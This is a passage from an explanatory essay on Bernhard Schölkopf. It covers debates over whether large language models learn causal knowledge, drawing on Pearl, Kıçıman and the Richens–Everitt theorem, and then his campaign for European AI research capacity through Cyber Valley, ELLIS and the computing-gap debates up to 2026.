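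The earlier methods had to infer the causal direction from the shape of the data, as with the scatter around Y = X², without knowing what the variables were. GPT-4 received only the variable names, and anyone who knows that mountains are cold can tell from the names that altitude affects temperature. The pairs had also been online for years, and the team's own checks indicated that GPT-4 had memorised part of the dataset.

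In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that LLMs recite causal facts that people have already written down. Kıçıman accepted part of this. On Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast, he said that his team cannot tell how likely a model is to have memorised any particular fact, but can show that it turns a fact it has seen into the right answer in a new context.

The results of another of their experiments are harder to explain as recall. In one story, Alice catches a ball that would otherwise have hit a brick wall with a window behind it. Her catch was not necessary to save the window, because the wall would have stopped the ball. But it was sufficient, because the window would have been safe even if the wall had collapsed. GPT-4 classified about 86% of such cases correctly, while GPT-3.5 did poorly. Since the stories came from well-known papers, the researchers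 also wrote new ones about someone dropping a test tube in a laboratory, and got similar results.

GPT-4 had usable causal knowledge and could apply it to stories it had not read. For a doctor or an engineer asking about a familiar subject, it may not matter whether the model recalled the answer or reasoned its way there. But it matters a great deal for two proteins that nobody has studied, because their names would give the model no clue to the answer, and the 97% score is not evidence of how it would do in that case.

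### What text and action add

Amit Sharma, one of Kıçıman's co-authors, had expected LLMs to fail for much the same reason as Schölkopf's argument suggests. In the Microsoft Research podcast, he recalls being "quite smug" because he believed that causality needs data from interventions and that language models had only observations. Then he asked ChatGPT whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it answered both questions correctly.

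Judea Pearl has explained why this doesn't contradict any theorem. He arranges causal questions on a ladder, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Nobody can answer a question on one rung using only information from the rungs below. In The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl says that the input to LLMs is what doctors have concluded about patients who smoke, rather than observations of the patients themselves, so it already contains information from the higher rungs.

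In the drug example, a model trained on the patients' records would learn that 78% of those who took the drug recovered. A model trained on medical journals might be trained on a sentence reporting that 60% of those given the drug in a randomised trial recovered. Learning to predict that sentence is ordinary statistical learning, but the number in it is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). A model can learn such numbers even if its training text is i.i.d., because some of the text reports interventions.

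LLM agents also intervene for themselves. A programming agent changes a line, runs the program, sees what breaks and tries again, and developers can train it on the results. Passive training can also help agents learn to experiment. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents only to imitate records of an expert's experiments. When allowed to act during testing, the agents experimented successfully on causal structures they had not seen in training.

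This is the strongest reply to Schölkopf. On this view, his mathematics is correct, but LLMs are not passive observers of one unchanging distribution. The reply is compatible with his own Leopoldina answer that causes can be found if one can intervene. Pearl still doubts that LLMs would manage without other people's conclusions. He would test one by giving it raw data and a choice of experiments, but no articles from the internet, and he expects it to fail. However, he sees no obstacle to achieving general intelligence by combining LLMs with explicit causal calculation.

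### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind considered an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of its environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They proved that if the agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of known changes to the environment, one can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. The model is more accurate when regret is lower, and exact when regret is zero. The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the environment itself and that different changes call for different decisions.

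In an invented example, everyone takes the drug, so 60% of patients would recover. An agent bets on whether a patient will recover and wins the same amount for either correct bet. If some outside event prevents recovery with probability q, the chance of recovery becomes 0.60 × (1 − q). This drops below one half once q passes 1/6, so a well-informed agent switches its bet there. Someone who sees only the switch can calculate the original recovery rate as 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.60. An agent that had mistaken the 78% for the drug's effect would not switch until q reached about 0.36, and it would lose more often than it won when q was between 1/6 and that value.

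The theorem supports Schölkopf's view that causal knowledge is necessary, since an agent without it can't cope with a wide enough range of changes. It supports his critics more on how a machine can get that knowledge. It requires no special architecture and no causal graph supplied by people, so any network that is robust in this sense must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained it. The theorem doesn't establish whether LLMs are that robust, which has to be tested by experiment.

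### His cautions and the record by December 2026

In 2019 Schölkopf said that machines were poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to a related one, which is no longer true of the best systems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A machine that couldn't transfer what it knew would score far lower, though well over half of the projects still fall short.

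Schölkopf also explained the successes of machine learning by saying that the future looked like the past. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One can still call this pattern recognition, the term Schölkopf used in 2024, but then the term also covers much of what mathematicians do.

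Weak transfer was also his reason for calling superintelligence "hype" in 2019, and that reason has largely gone.

These two results don't address the other cautions. A mathematical proof has no confounders, and OpenAI released this one with a version that a computer can check line by line, so it is a good example of a fiction machine paired with a verification machine. Freelance clients want a design or a working program, and they rarely ask anyone to find an unknown cause in raw measurements. Neither result shows whether a vision system will recognise a cow on a beach, whether a network can recover causal variables from images, or whether a machine can learn from as few examples as a child does. No benchmark score could overturn the central proof about passive data.

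## The case for AI research capacity in Europe, 2018 to 2026

Schölkopf was campaigning for European AI research before LLMs became prominent. At first, the main worry was that Europe was losing researchers. Since 2023, he and his allies have also had to deal with computers that cost more than any research institute can afford.

### Cyber Valley and the open letter

Scientists, companies and politicians founded Cyber Valley in 2016, according to Cyber Valley's *2022* (2026). It is a cluster of academic research, company laboratories and start-ups around Tübingen and Stuttgart. Schölkopf, a co-founder, explained the idea in his 2023 interview with Leopoldina. He said that the best graduates used to aim for a career in science, but many now want to join a top industrial laboratory, so a region that wants to attract them needs universities, company laboratories and start-ups together.

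The *ELLIS Open Letter* (2018) describes a cycle in which companies open laboratories near strong universities because they are competing for the same people. The laboratories then make the area more attractive to students and train professionals, some of whom start companies.

Researchers from six countries published the letter on 24 April 2018. The University of Tübingen's *Spitzenforscher fordern europäisches Institut für maschinelles Lernen* (2018) lists their institutions, including Schölkopf's Max Planck institute, Cambridge, Amsterdam, ETH Zurich, the Hebrew University and the French institute INRIA. TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab* counted 20 signatories, while Science|Business later wrote of almost 200, presumably because others had added their names. The letter is a joint statement, but it compares AI with the first two industrial revolutions, as Schölkopf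 had done in a newspaper the month before.

The signatories wrote that Europe was not keeping up, that many of the best places to do a doctorate were in North America, and that basic research was moving into companies that paid higher salaries. In the original version, which ELLIS (2021) reproduced in a slide deck, they wrote that "all" of the companies doing top research were under American or Chinese control. The version now on the ELLIS website has "most" instead. "There is no shortage of funding for AI research", they wrote, but it was extremely hard to attract outstanding researchers, and American companies were constantly trying to hire the ones Europe still had.

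Schölkopf and other researchers proposed a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which 21 states funded jointly and which has sites in several countries. Each ELLIS laboratory would need about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million within ten years. Researchers from other countries would choose each country's fellows, to keep local politics out of appointments. Fellows could found companies, and ELLIS would keep only a modest share of those founded in partner countries. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported the plan partly because he thought Europe could offer "moral leadership", according to Cyber Valley's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*.

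### What ELLIS became

The signatories wanted governments to begin that year. Instead, Schölkopf and other researchers, including Sepp Hochreiter, Cordelia Schmid and Max Welling, founded ELLIS as a professional society in Montreal in December (ELLIS, 2018). The society had no public funding yet and expected companies to sponsor a few doctoral posts and fellowships.

ELLIS then grew as a network of "units" at existing universities and institutes. Its position paper (ELLIS, 2020) sets a minimum investment of €1.5 million a year per unit for at least five years, a twentieth of the annual budget the letter suggested for a single laboratory. By June 2023, 39 units had together committed more than €300 million over five years, little more than the minimum.

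Schölkopf singles out ELLIS's doctoral programme. Each student has two supervisors from the network and spends at least six months at an institution abroad or in a European company's laboratory. The first central admissions round, in 2020, drew 1,339 applicants. Schölkopf told Leopoldina that supervision in two countries could connect places such as Cambridge and Zurich, and that students would not get this in the same way in America. This is an advantage, though a modest one compared with an American company's salaries and computers. In a position paper, G6 (2025), a group of large European research organisations, proposed working with the programme to support doctoral students who combine AI with another science.

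ELLIS now has 52 sites in 21 countries, more than 2,300 members and over 500 doctoral students and postdocs, according to its *Resources for Journalists* page. It selects Fellows and Scholars as its senior and early-career leaders, and reported 701 of them in October 2026. The page for journalists still lists 560, evidently the count before that year's selection.

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen comes closest to the laboratory described in the letter. The Hector Foundation is giving it €100 million over ten years and the state of Baden-Württemberg is adding €25 million, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. The institute launched in July 2023 with Schölkopf as scientific director. Four group leaders joined that autumn, and the institute planned to recruit up to 15, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute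 Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*. The state's science minister formally opened the institute in June 2024, by which time the state had put more than €370 million into Cyber Valley, idw (2024) reported.

If spending had risen steadily from zero to the annual budget in the letter, one laboratory would have cost about €250 million over its first ten years. The Tübingen institute has half that amount, and one private donor provides four-fifths of it. At the launch, Schölkopf said in a statement published by ELLIS that the institute's research would be "anchored in European values". ELLIS elsewhere lists those values as openness, collaboration and societal impact, which American universities would also claim.

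Two careers illustrate what such programmes can and cannot do. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French LLM company Mistral AI, once attended the Machine Learning Summer School in Tübingen, part of a series Schölkopf co-founded. ELLIS reported that Mensch returned in September 2026 to speak to the school's more than 250 students about AI in Europe. Giambattista Parascandolo of OpenAI, a former ELLIS doctoral student, also spoke there. The letter's signatories hoped for more careers like Mensch's and feared losing people like Parascandolo. Data on where all ELLIS graduates go would be stronger evidence than these two examples.

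### Three options for language models

Leopoldina's interviewer said that only a few American companies could afford the billions it costs to train an LLM, and asked Schölkopf whether Europe stood any chance. He named three options.

Europeans could train a model from scratch, but universities and even Max Planck institutes lack the computing power. They could fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further for a particular task. This takes much less computing power, but someone else must have built a good model and made it available. Or their programs could send requests to OpenAI's or Google's models over the company's interface. This requires no training, but the company controls the price and the access.

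Schölkopf chose none of the three options. All three begin with something American companies have already done, which Europeans would copy, adapt or rent. He said that "we should not just chase after the Americans" and should make sure that innovation happens in Europe as well. The word "just" does not rule out training large models as well, and ELLIS had asked for the computers to do that about six months earlier.

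The first option has since become harder. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, estimates that a world-class European AI developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The lower figure is 240 times what the ELLIS Institute Tübingen is to receive over ten years. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, tell readers to forget about a European equivalent of Anthropic's model Mythos, because Europe cannot close the gap quickly.

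The third option carries a political risk that the interview did not cover. Ginis and colleagues also warn about how much a single order from Washington can do. In June 2026 Euronews ran an opinion piece on the same danger, *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026). A company that has built its products on an American interface has no quick remedy if it loses access. A fine-tuned model on its own computers would keep running, so the second option is safer than the third, even where the rented model is better.

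Table.Media's *AI* (2026) reported in January that European experts and research sponsors were trying to get ahead by pursuing alternatives to LLMs, and that the German innovation agency SPRIND had initiated one of the projects. This aim resembles Schölkopf's call for innovation in Europe, though the funders may not have got it from him.

### The computing gap

In a June 2023 statement, ELLIS (2023) put the cost of a supercomputer for GPT-4 at well over €1 billion. It accepted that performance kept improving with more training data, so the best results would require vast computing power. The emphasis had changed since 2018, when the letter's signatories thought it was harder to attract people than to find money.

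In the statement, ELLIS proposed one or more public computing centres, built where energy is clean and cheap, and an intergovernmental research organisation with institutions across Europe to use them. The chips that train a large model must be in one place to exchange data quickly enough, but the researchers can work anywhere, and at OpenAI they often don't know where their programs are running.

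One objection is that a research network doesn't supply computers, and that even with them it might be too scattered to compete. Holger Hoos, who co-founded a parallel initiative called CLAIRE, wants a central institute as well as a network. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, he called for "critical mass", with up to 800 researchers at a site modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a later viewpoint in which Hoos and Morten Irgens say that spreading computers around Europe is not enough.

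ELLIS responded in 2023 that a single site would probably absorb much of the EU's money without attracting the talent, and that researchers at the best existing centres might then leave Europe. As an example of dispersed work, it cited BLOOM, an openly available multilingual LLM that more than 1,000 researchers from over 250 institutions had developed together and trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay.

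BLOOM shows that people in many places can build a large model together once a public machine exists. Competing at the frontier is harder, and here Hoos has the stronger case, because somebody has to decide which model gets most of the machine for months and keep a large team working on it. Unlike a company, a network of professors who value the freedom to choose their own problems can't order its members to do that, and ELLIS doesn't say in its plan who would decide.

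Schölkopf may not be firmly on one side. He contributed to a manifesto, drafted at a meeting in Bologna, for a European Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. Unibo Magazine quotes Pierluigi Contucci, one of the organisers, describing the centre as "a cohesive institution" with a strong scientific core, which sounds closer to Hoos's institute than to a network. In *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?*, Tremolada asked who would pay for it, since earlier calls for a "CERN for AI" had not produced a common budget.

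In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The fund is to finance four of these computing centres. They are to have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the Commission's earlier "AI factories", according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025).

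Schölkopf was then president of ELLIS, which welcomed the plan. According to ELLIS (2025), he, Yann LeCun and Nuria Oliver argued in an opinion piece for *Handelsblatt*, *El País* and *Les Echos* that AI requires more than infrastructure, and that Europe also needed a lasting commitment to research and to attracting talented people. ELLIS also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, crediting its models to talent-focused teams. DeepSeek is a good example of what skilled people can do, though it is a single company rather than a network.

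InvestAI's €20 billion for all four gigafactories is less than the Centre for Future Generations' estimate for one world-class developer. InvestAI aims to "mobilise" the wider €200 billion, so much of that money has to come from private investors. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint in Science|Business, concluded that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

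Schölkopf and his co-authors are right that chips are of little use without people who know how to use them. But good researchers choose employers partly for their computers. The 2018 letter put facilities and computing infrastructure first in its list of what would make ELLIS competitive. If Europe trains more researchers without narrowing the computing gap, American companies will have more people to recruit.

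The campaign continued in 2026. Schölkopf was listed for a panel called "Building Europe's AI-Powered Innovation Economy" at the Tech Europe conference on 1 June. Tech Europe's *Bernhard Schölkopf* lists the politician Cem Özdemir and speakers from the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd and the consultancy Horváth on the same panel. In November LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of two European AI companies asked the EU to reserve money for AI in its 2028–2034 budget, according to Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026).

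### Amazon and independence

The 2018 letter promised basic research "independent of industry interests". Schölkopf was working part-time for Amazon when it appeared and continued until 2023. The letter's original version listed Amazon's Tübingen laboratory among the company laboratories that strengthen the places around them. By 2021 Amazon, one of the American companies competing for Europe's researchers, was also working with ELLIS's doctoral programme.

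The signatories wanted more ties with companies, governed by rules. Researchers could split their time between ELLIS and a company, which would give companies a reason to settle nearby. Researchers would be free to publish the results of joint research, and simple rules on intellectual property would ensure that the public benefited from public funding.

In 2019, Times Higher Education asked Schölkopf whether offers from technology companies tempted him. He said that industrial laboratories could be "amazingly attractive", but that none had historically been as stable as academia. He suggested that many of the most surprising developments come from academia because tenure gives people complete freedom and independence.

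That is a good defence of his own position, because a Max Planck director can leave Amazon and still have a laboratory. The argument is weaker for a doctoral student who spends up to half of the programme in a company and may want a job there afterwards. The right to publish doesn't protect the student's choice of topic, which a company can influence just by hosting the projects it finds useful.

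None of this shows that Amazon shaped Schölkopf's proposals. More public money for research that anyone can read does not obviously favour one company, although Amazon gains from having more trained people near its laboratory. The Bologna manifesto goes further than the letter in one respect, since its contributors want to balance industrial partnerships against the public interest and protect young companies from being bought too early.
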